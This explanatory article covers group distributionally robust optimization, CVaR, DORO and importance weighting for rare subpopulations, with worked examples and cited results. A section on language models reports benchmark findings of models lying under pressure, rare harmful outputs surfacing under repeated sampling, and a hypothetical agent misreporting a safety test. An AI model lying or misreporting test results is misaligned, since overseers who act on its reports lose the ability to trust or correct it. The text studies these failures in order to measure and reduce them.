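# Worst-group objectives and distributionally robust optimization for rare subpopulations

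## Average error, group error and the worst-group objective

A worst-group objective trains a machine-learning model to reduce its loss on whichever part of the data it handles worst, instead of its average loss over all the data. The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Researchers developed it because a model can do very well on average and still be wrong much of the time on a small, recognizable group of cases. Most of the early work concerns classifiers, models that sort images or sentences into categories, and the basic ideas are easiest to see there. Language models can have the same problem, for example if they lie in a small group of cases.

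### Loss, error and what an average conceals

A classifier is trained on examples, each an input *x* (such as a photograph) with its correct label *y* (such as the kind of bird in it). The model has many adjustable parameters, written θ. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number that is higher for worse predictions, and training adjusts θ in small steps that lower the loss. The error rate is the share of examples the model gets wrong. Training uses the loss because a small change in θ usually leaves the error rate unchanged, so the error rate doesn't show which way to adjust θ.

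Error on the training examples can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the model may have memorized them. Developers therefore hold some examples back and measure test error on those. The generalization gap is the difference between training error and test error. Many modern networks are overparameterized, meaning large enough to fit every training example, so their training error can fall to zero while their test error stays well above it. Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly, such as penalizing large parameter values or stopping training early.

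The usual procedure minimizes the mean loss over the *n* training examples. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), also called average training.

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Average error weights every example equally, so a group (a named part of the data) affects it in proportion to the group's size. Suppose a model errs on 1% of a majority group that holds 98% of the data and on 40% of a minority group that holds the other 2%. The average error is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40%, or 1.78%. A reader who sees only this average can't tell that the worst-group error is 40%.

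The average error limits how high a group's error can be. Let the average error be *e*, and let a group with share *p* of the data have error *g*. The group contributes *p* × *g* to the average, and the rest of the data cannot contribute a negative amount, so *g* is at most *e*/*p*. With *e* = 1.78% and *p* = 2%, the limit is 89%, which a model would reach if all its errors fell within the group. Once the average error is as large as the group's share, the limit is 100%, and the model could be wrong on every example in the group. To guarantee at most 5% error on a group with a 2% share from the average error alone, a developer needs an average error of at most 0.1%.

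Errors concentrate in particular groups, often because of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label for most training examples but not for some groups. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that learned to recognize pneumonia from metal tokens in chest X-rays, which differed between hospitals, instead of from signs of the disease. Researchers who suspect such a pattern usually form one group for each combination of label and misleading attribute. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) did this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the background classifies nearly all the others correctly, and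 if the background is also easier to learn than the bird, minimizing average error does little to make the model learn the bird. Sagawa and colleagues reported resulting errors of 3% on average and 40% on waterbirds on land.

### Three objectives

Average training presumes that the model will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. Robust optimization, an older branch of applied mathematics, drops probabilities altogether and prepares for the single worst case that could occur. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe that as often too conservative for practical use, and present distributionally robust optimization (DRO) as a blend of the two. DRO keeps the expected loss but takes it under the worst of several possible data distributions:

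$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

For each model θ, the formula finds the highest expected loss under any distribution *Q* in the set 𝒬, then selects the model for which that highest loss is lowest. The objective depends heavily on the choice of 𝒬, called the uncertainty set (Kuhn and colleagues say "ambiguity set"). If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, the objective is average training again. If it contains every possible distribution, the worst one puts all its weight on the single most damaging example, and the objective is robust optimization. Useful sets lie between these extremes, but they are easy to make too large. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a broad, general set can produce a model trained for distributions that no one will encounter. When nobody can name the groups, a developer can guard against high loss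 on every sufficiently large slice of the data, which leads to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction alpha of cases.

Group DRO builds the uncertainty set from groups that someone has named. Let there be *m* of them, with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and write $L_g(\theta)$ for the model's expected loss on group *g*. The set consists of all mixtures of the groups, one for each list of weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that are non-negative and add up to one. Under any such mixture the expected loss is

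$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

This is a weighted average of the group losses, and no weighted average can exceed the largest number that goes into it. Putting all the weight on the worst group attains that largest number exactly. So the maximum over infinitely many mixtures equals a maximum over *m* groups, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ L_g(\theta)$$

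Sagawa and colleagues describe the optimum, in linear programming terms, as a vertex. The possible group weights form a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three groups, and each vertex puts all the weight on one group.

Because of this equivalence, group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the groups. If the minority group grew to half of all cases, the model with 1% and 40% error would have an average error of 20.5%, and no change in the proportions could raise it above 40%. Lowering the worst group's loss therefore lowers the highest average loss that any future mix of the same groups could produce. It gives no guarantee about changes within a group, such as waterbirds on land being photographed at night. The method also needs a group label for every training example, though not for the examples the model is later used on. If one group is hard for reasons no model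 can fix, such as blurred pictures or wrong labels, it may have the highest loss throughout training, and the method will keep prioritizing it over groups that could still improve.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then on 100 billion more from sources chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. The resulting model continues text and does not reliably answer questions.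 In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large pretrained model completing a sentence about the American president in 2006 correctly names George W. Bush, then produces rambling text about executive orders and calendar trivia.

Fine-tuning on examples comes next. The model is still trained with next-token loss, but the text now consists of prompts paired with responses worth imitating, so the model learns to answer. According to Lambert, the early recipe used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other language models.

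Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Developers can train a second model, the reward model, to predict these marks and then tune the language model to produce responses that it scores highly, or they can tune the language model directly on the pairs. The marks can be assigned without anyone judging each pair. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model usually reasons better.

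In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, and a grader scores them. One sampled response is a rollout; the grader may be a person, another model or a fixed rule. Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on roughly 105,000 prompts this way. For mathematics a program compared the answer with a reference and gave 1 or 0, for code it ran tests, and for open-ended conversation a second language model gave a score between 0 and 1. The method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward, and makes the above-average rollouts more likely. (The "group" in that name is the set of rollouts for one prompt. It has nothing to do with the groups of group DRO.)

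All of these stages optimize an average over tokens, examples, pairs or rollouts. The bound *e*/*p* therefore still applies, so the loss can be high on any sufficiently rare kind of prompt even when the average loss is low.

### Honesty, correctness and two kinds of rarity

Most of the graders just described check whether an answer is correct or good, which is different from checking whether the model is honest. A model is honest if it does not assert what it believes is false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty by comparing what the model says under pressure with what it believes, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth. They first give the model a task that creates a reason to say something false, such as drafting a press statement. To find the belief, they then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and check that the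 answers agree.

A more knowledgeable model is not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The ten models that Ren and colleagues list had lying rates of 27% to 63% on the benchmark. People wrote the prompts to provoke lies, so these are not rates for everyday use.

This matters for training because grading honesty requires knowing what the model believes, and an answer key does not contain that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Even Ren and colleagues' procedure, which uses a language model to read the answers, agreed with manual labels in only 86.4% of 150 checked cases.

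Dishonesty can be rare because few prompts trigger it or because the model seldom lies on any given prompt. The second kind is possible because a language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can yield an honest answer one time and a lie the next. Suppose two assistants each lie in one answer out of 10,000. The first lies every time someone raises a certain subject, which happens in one prompt in 10,000. The second has a one in 10,000 chance of lying on any prompt. Both have the same average error. If the developers have named that subject as a group, the worst-group error under group DRO is 100% for the first assistant and 0.01% for the second. Group DRO takes the maximum over groups of inputs but still averages over prompts and random draws within each group, so it can expose lies concentrated on rare inputs but does almost nothing about rare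 lies on ordinary inputs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a worst-case and an aggregate measure of risk. Both use the probability, for each prompt, that a sampled output shows the unwanted behavior. The worst-query risk is the highest such probability among the prompts. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every prompt once. The aggregate risk can be large even when the worst-query risk is tiny. For example, if a million prompts each carry a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

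Rare harmful outputs do occur in existing models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its likeliest next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The 10,000-sample figures require a very accurate grader, because wrongly flagging just one in 10,000 harmless responses would produce at least one false hit on about 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, provided the grader errs about equally often on every model.

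In practice, reinforcement learning rarely samples such outputs. With eight rollouts per prompt, a lie that occurs once in 10,000 samples appears in about one of every 1,250 visits to the prompt, and on the other visits the grader has no lie to penalize.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single lie can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over long periods counts. Developers can then keep collecting data and retraining, and the losses before each correction stay small. In a formal version of his argument, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, though he can justify this for neural networks only heuristically. The argument also requires that the damage a system can do before retraining be small compared with everything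 at stake. A chatbot that occasionally claims to have enjoyed a novel may meet that condition, but an AI agent that reports whether a safety test passed may not if people act on the report before anyone checks it. Developers therefore have to decide whether to train a model to be honest on average or in the worst case, and if in the worst case, over which prompts and how many of its possible answers.

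## Robust training when the subpopulations are unknown, to 2019

Group DRO needs group labels, which are often unavailable. A company that runs a speech recognizer may not know its users' accents, or which accents it serves badly. Researchers therefore looked for ways to protect every sufficiently large subpopulation without identifying any. They took the mathematics from operations research, where it was used to handle uncertainty in quantities such as customer demand and market prices.

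### From inventory problems to training data

Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf's uncertainty set contained every demand distribution with that mean and variance. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such a set includes implausible ones that plentiful data would rule out.

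Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, instead used the set of all distributions close to the observed frequencies. They measured closeness with a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. They chose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a probability of, for example, about 95%, which makes the set a statistical confidence region. They also showed that, for most common divergences, a computer can solve the robust version of a linear problem efficiently.

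A confidence region shrinks as data accumulate, so with enough data this method becomes ordinary training on the average loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, kept the radius fixed to guard against real differences between the training data and later cases, such as a new mix of users. Collecting more data from the old mix does not remove those differences.

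One can picture their method as a game against an adversary who gives each of the *n* training examples a weight $r_i$. The weights cannot be negative and must average one. Training minimizes the highest weighted loss that the adversary can produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{r}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i)\le\rho$$

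Here *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when all weights equal one, and ρ is the radius of the ball. With *f*(*r*) = (*r* − 1)², the chi-squared divergence, the constraint limits the variance of the weights. The adversary puts the extra weight on the examples with the highest losses, which requires no group labels.

Training against a larger uncertainty set takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong proved that, with the chi-squared ball and $n$ training examples, the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. For one of the more permissive divergences they studied, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and halving the gap takes eight times as much. In their simulations, the robust models had lower losses on the hardest cases and moderately higher average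 losses.

### Conditional value at risk

A simpler constraint is to cap every weight at 1/α. The adversary then does best by giving the maximum weight to the worst fraction α of the examples and none to the rest. The objective becomes CVaR at level α, the average loss over that worst fraction. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked out how to minimize it for investors who wanted to limit large losses on a portfolio. They showed that it equals the minimum of an expression with one extra variable, *t*:

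$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta)=\min_{t}\left\{\,t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell(\theta;x,y)-t)\big]\right\}$$

This is the dual form. Raising *t* by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and decreases the second by that amount times the share of cases with losses above *t*, divided by α. The two changes cancel when a fraction α of the losses lie above *t*, so the best *t* is the threshold where the worst fraction begins. The second term is then the average excess over the threshold among those worst cases, and adding *t* gives their average loss.

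Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 95 of its 100 training examples and 2.0 on the other five. The mean loss is 0.195. The worst 10% consists of the five high-loss examples and any five of the others, so CVaR at 10% is (5 × 2.0 + 5 × 0.1)/10 = 1.05. The dual form gives the same answer at *t* = 0.1. Only the five high-loss examples exceed that threshold, each by 1.9, so the expected excess is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and the dual value is 0.1 + 0.095/0.1 = 1.05. Any other *t* gives a higher value, for example 1.25 at *t* = 0.5.

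CVaR also limits the average loss of every subpopulation whose share *p* is at least α. Write $\mathbb{E}_g$ for the average within such a subpopulation. For any *t*,

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\ell]\ \le\ t+\mathbb{E}_g[\max(0,\ell-t)]\ \le\ t+\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ell-t)]\ \le\ t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ell-t)]$$

The first step holds because no loss exceeds *t* plus its own excess over *t*. The second applies the *e*/*p* limit again, with the excess in place of the error. The last uses *p* ≥ α. The bound holds for every *t*, including the one that minimizes the right-hand side, which then equals CVaR. In the example, no group of ten or more examples can have an average loss above 1.05, however the group is defined. A group of five can still have an average of 2.0, because the bound from CVaR at 10% covers only groups that contain at least 10% of the examples.

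The dual form is convenient for training because a developer can adjust θ and *t* together in small steps, using an ordinary average over the data. Examples with losses below *t* have no effect on θ, and those above it count 1/α times as much as usual. If the loss is a convex function of θ, which it is not for neural networks, the whole expression is convex too, so any local minimum an optimizer finds is also a global minimum.

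Duchi and Namkoong worked through an example in which CVaR recovers the worst-group solution without group labels. Several groups of data points each scatter around their own center, and the task is to choose one point with a low squared distance to the data. Minimizing the average loss gives the overall mean, which lies close to the largest group. As α falls toward zero, the CVaR solution moves to the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest group center, which is the worst-group solution. In this example, high losses come mainly from the distance between the chosen point and a group's center because all the groups scatter equally widely, which is rare in real data.

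### Minority users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applied the chi-squared ball to services that retrain on their own users' data. If such a service works badly for a minority group, some of the group's members stop using it. The next model then trains on less data from that group and serves it worse, so more members leave.

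Their model of this process runs in rounds. Write $\lambda_k$ for the expected number of users from group *k*, $L_k$ for the group's average loss, ν for the fraction of users who stay (which falls as the loss rises) and $b_k$ for the number of new users per round:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(L_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k$$

Minimizing average loss can make an initially fair model unfair over time. Suppose half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, the service must give everyone the same number, and each user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the answer they want. Average loss is lowest at the mean, 0, where everyone has a loss of 1. If the +1 group becomes slightly larger by chance, the mean moves toward +1, the −1 group's loss rises, and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the equal split is unstable when retention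 falls exponentially with loss, so any small imbalance grows.

If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha_{\min}$ of the users in a round, a chi-squared ball of radius $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$ contains every group's distribution, so the robust loss is an upper bound on every group's loss. The developer needs a lower bound on the smallest share, but not group labels or the number of groups. If the robust loss is also low enough, each group keeps enough users to stay above $\alpha_{\min}$ in the next round, and the guarantee still applies. How low it must be depends on the retention function, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to check in practice.

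The upper limit can also be very loose. For the 100 losses above, an $\alpha_{\min}$ of 10% gives a radius of 81. Moving all the weight onto the five worst examples uses only 19 of that, so the robust loss is 2.0, although no group with a 10% share can have an average loss above 1.05. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-squared ball because it was easy to optimize and did better than other divergence balls in their tests.

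The first simulation had two groups that started with 1,000 users each and shared a linear classifier. One boundary works well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone is no better than chance on the other. Users left in proportion to the classifier's errors. When the classifier was trained to minimize average loss, one group dwindled and its accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs. Robust training kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

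Hashimoto and colleagues then tested text autocompletion with people. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets estimated to be in either African-American English or Standard American English, and varied the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. A thousand crowd workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one of the models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and answered whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers in the retention model to project what would happen over many rounds. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority did slightly worse.

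The workers only stood in for speakers of each dialect, and the departures were simulated, so the results are better evidence of model quality than of how real users behave over time. Unexpectedly, the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority under robust training. The workers' comments suggested that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, which the training loss did not capture. Hashimoto and colleagues advised against using the method to decide on loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss cases it protects may not come from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

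### Why the classifier may not change

Classification poses a more basic problem, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Users of a classifier care about its error rate, which scores each example as 0 or 1. For CVaR the consequence takes one line, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) give in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. If the average error is *e*, the worst fraction α of cases includes all the errors, or consists entirely of errors when *e* is larger than α. So

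$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

This is the same *e*/*p* limit that applies to any group under average training. It depends on the classifier only through *e*, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. At α = 10%, a classifier whose 5% error falls evenly on everyone has a CVaR of 50%, and so does one whose 5% error falls entirely on a minority group, so the objective does not favor the first. Hu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for divergence balls in general, provided the worst-case error stays below 100%.

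Hu and colleagues proved two further results showing that the problem can persist when developers train on a smooth loss instead of the error rate. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training on the usual classification losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest average error. With limited data and an ordinary two-class model, any point where robust training settles is also a point where average training could settle with a steeper loss, one that penalizes badly wrong predictions more heavily.

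A steeper loss can still change the classifier when the model is too simple to fit everyone, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, where a single straight boundary had to serve both groups. But given Hu and colleagues' results, there is no general reason to expect a lower error rate on minority groups. The objection is weaker for tasks such as predicting a number, where the loss that training makes robust is itself the quantity of interest.

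Randomized classifiers can also avoid it. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each with 10% error, with at most one wrong on any example. Each alone has a CVaR of 100% at α = 10%. If the system picks one of the five uniformly at random for each example, no example has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, and CVaR falls to 20%. The average error is still 10%, but the errors are spread over more examples.

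Hu and colleagues traced the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. The adversary can put its weight on the misclassified examples regardless of what they have in common, so only the total number of errors matters. They had the user sort the training data into groups, by class, subcategory, or the time and place of collection, and required the adversary to give all examples in a group the same weight. If the radius is large enough to allow any mixture of the groups, this becomes group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues later applied to neural networks. Later work on text restricted CVaR similarly by grouping documents by topic.

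Experiments supported the diagnosis. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers in twelve settings, eight with classes as groups and four with subcategories. They measured both the ordinary error and the worst-case error, meaning the error under the worst allowed change in group shares. Compared with average training, the unstructured divergence ball had a higher ordinary error in all twelve settings and reduced the worst-case error in only two. The structured version reduced the worst-case error in eleven. On a letter-recognition dataset with classes as groups, the worst-case error was 36.6% for average training, 34.7% for the unstructured ball and 22.5% for the structured version. The structured version had a higher ordinary error than average training, 19.3% against 14.3%. Hu and colleagues tested the structured version on the kind of shift it was trained for, which gave it an advantage,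 but developers who can name the relevant groups would have that advantage too.

### Outliers and wrong labels

Mislabelled examples and members of a neglected group both have high losses, so an objective that concentrates on high losses also concentrates on labelling mistakes. If 1% of the labels are wrong and those examples all have high losses, CVaR at 5% can put a fifth of its weight on them. Hashimoto and colleagues had left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

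Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested how much damage outliers do on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. On the original data, both CVaR and the chi-squared ball gave lower accuracy than training on the average loss, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained a model in the usual way, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, the robust methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, training on the average loss suffered only slightly, but the robust methods deteriorated badly again. The label-flipping result is clearer evidence than the deletion result, because deleting the hardest fifth of a dataset may also remove correctly labelled people whose cases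 are unusual.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses from each training batch, computes the robust objective (CVaR or chi-squared) on the rest and updates the model. The developer has to guess ε, which should be at least the true share of outliers.

Zhai and colleagues proved that the worst group's loss on clean data is at most three times the larger of two quantities. One is the DORO objective on the contaminated data. The other is

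$$\frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where σ is an upper limit on the root mean square of the loss. This second quantity makes the guarantee weak for small groups. With α = 10% and ε = 1%, three times the expression is about 3.0σ, while any group with a 10% share has an average loss of at most 3.2σ even if nobody trains for robustness. The theorem also concerns the objective, and the step-by-step algorithm may not reach its minimum. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The idea of filtering has outlasted this particular algorithm: *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) builds a similar filter into a smoother robust objective.

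The filter helped on all three datasets that Zhai and colleagues tried. Besides COMPAS, they used CelebA and CivilComments. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of faces in which the model must recognize blond hair, and CivilComments has 269,038 online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. The table gives the error on the worst group, in percent.

| Dataset | Average training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
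|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 31.2 | 31.8 | 30.9 | 32.7 | 30.8 |
| CelebA | 46.1 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 31.7 |
| CivilComments | 35.4 | 36.1 | 32.0 | 34.5 | 32.8 |

The gains over average training are large only on CelebA, where average error also rose from 5.0% to 17.2% with CVaR and 17.8% with the filtered chi-squared objective. Some of the differences between filtered and unfiltered versions are within the margin of error, including the one for chi-squared on CelebA. Training also remained unstable. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21.5 percentage points with CVaR, 16.8 with filtered CVaR and 8.6 with average training.

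The settings that worked best fit poorly with the theory. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a guarantee for it requires an α of 0.8% or less, but the methods did best with an α many times larger, around 25% for the two DORO versions. In a separate test with α fixed at 20%, the best ε was 0.5%. Filtering out that share of the data could remove more than half of the smallest group if its members had the highest losses, and the method has no way to distinguish them from mislabelled examples.

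In these experiments, Zhai and colleagues trained their models without group labels, but they used a separate validation set with group labels to choose which version of each model to keep. They also tested ways of choosing without group labels, such as taking the version with the lowest CVaR, but none was satisfactory.

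## Group DRO and the discovery that it needs strong regularization, 2018 to 2020

A developer who has group labels can make a small group count for more by giving its examples a larger weight in the loss. This method, called reweighting, is much older than group DRO. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019, first released in 2018), Byrd and Lipton found that the weights can lose nearly all their effect on a large neural network if training goes on long enough. Group DRO influences a model only through weights on the losses, so it faces the same problem.

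### Weights that stop mattering

If a model is too simple to fit all its training data, it must make some errors, and the loss weights influence which examples it gets wrong. A network that can fit every example doesn't have to accept a higher loss on one to lower the loss on another. Byrd and Lipton tested whether loss weights still matter for such a network by training one to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 small pictures of each. They multiplied the loss on one class by factors from 1 down to 1/256, which gave 17 weightings between 256:1 and 1:256. They trained each version for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) from nine random starting points and recorded what share of the test pictures it classified as dogs.

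Early in training the weights shifted this share considerably, but the effect faded, and after 1,000 epochs the share had no clear relation to the weights. The networks also largely agreed on individual pictures. Byrd and Lipton combined the nine runs for each weighting by majority vote, and on average 82% of the 17 combined classifiers gave a test picture the same label. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, the figure was 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because majority voting removes some of the randomness, but they suggest that even a 256-fold weight changed the final classifier about as little as a new starting point did.

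Byrd and Lipton found the same result when they gave 5% of the training pictures the wrong label, and when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. But the differences between weightings took more than 100 epochs to fade, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Reweighting can therefore still have an effect in training runs of ordinary length.

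An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, preserved part of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, did not, although developers often use the two interchangeably as regularization. Batch normalization, which rescales the values passed between layers, also preserved some of the effect in one type of network, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. They found the role of the L2 penalty awkward because a developer who knows how much more the minority should count can calculate the right weights, but has no principled way to calculate how strong the penalty must be for those weights to take effect.

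### Why the effect fades

Each training step changes a model's parameters by a weighted sum of gradients, one for each example. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. When every loss is close to zero, the gradients usually are too, so multiplying some of them by 256 makes little difference. But the weights did affect earlier steps, so this alone doesn't explain why they have so little effect on the final classifier.

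A very small classifier shows what happens. It has one input *x*, computes the score *ax* + *b*, and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The training data consist of a positive example at *x* = 1 with weight *w* and a negative example at *x* = −1 with weight one. With the exponential loss, which behaves like the usual classification loss once an example is clearly on the correct side, the total is

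$$w\,e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-(a-b)}\;=\;e^{-a}\left(w\,e^{-b}+e^{b}\right)$$

For any slope *a*, the best *b* is half the natural logarithm of *w*, which puts the boundary between the classes at

$$x=-\frac{\ln w}{2a}$$

With equal weights the boundary is at 0, halfway between the examples. With *w* = 256 and a slope of *a* = 5 it is at −0.55, so the positive class gets more of the space. But a steeper slope always lowers the total loss, so training keeps raising *a*. At *a* = 20 the boundary is at −0.14, and it continues to move back toward the midpoint. The slope grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the weights take a long time to lose their effect.

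The example also explains why L2 regularization and dropout have different effects. L2 regularization penalizes large slopes, so *a* stops growing and the boundary stays shifted, whereas dropout does not limit *a* in this way. Byrd and Lipton suggested the same explanation for their results.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan proved a general version of this result for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, regardless of the weights. Their bound on the remaining distance to that boundary after *t* steps is proportional to 1/log *t*, and the weights affect only the constant factor. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights do change the final solution. The proof depends on the loss falling off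 exponentially, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights still affect the solution under losses that fall off more slowly.

### Three datasets with known groups

Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, so these results on fixed weights did not settle how it would perform. Hu and colleagues had tested their structured version mainly on linear models, which cannot fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on networks that can, using three datasets with known misleading patterns.

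The first dataset, Waterbirds, is the set of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of each kind on its usual background and 5% on the other. Sagawa and colleagues reported that training to minimize average loss led to far higher error on birds on the unusual background. The error was 40% for waterbirds on land, the group of 56 pictures, compared with 5% for waterbirds on water. For landbirds, it was 21% on water and 0.4% on land.

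In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. This gives enough pictures from the rare groups to measure their error accurately, and it makes choosing the training settings easier than it usually is in practice. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's validation set would normally be as unbalanced as the training set.

In CelebA, where the model must recognize blond hair, the misleading attribute is gender. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 training pictures.

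MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences often used a negation, so a model can guess "contradiction" when it finds a word such as "never" or "nothing". Three labels, each with or without a negation, make six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

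### The algorithm

To find the worst group exactly, a developer would have to calculate every group's loss over the whole dataset before each step, which would be too slow for a large network. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a running weight $q_g$ for each of the *m* groups and update it from samples. Each step has four parts:

1. Choose a group *g* at random, with equal probability for all groups, and draw an example from it.
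2. Calculate the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

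Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. That group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2, or 0.305. The four weights now add up to 1.055, and dividing by this gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each of the others. The parameter step then uses the weight 0.289. If the next example is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.05, its group's weight rises by only about 0.5% before the division.

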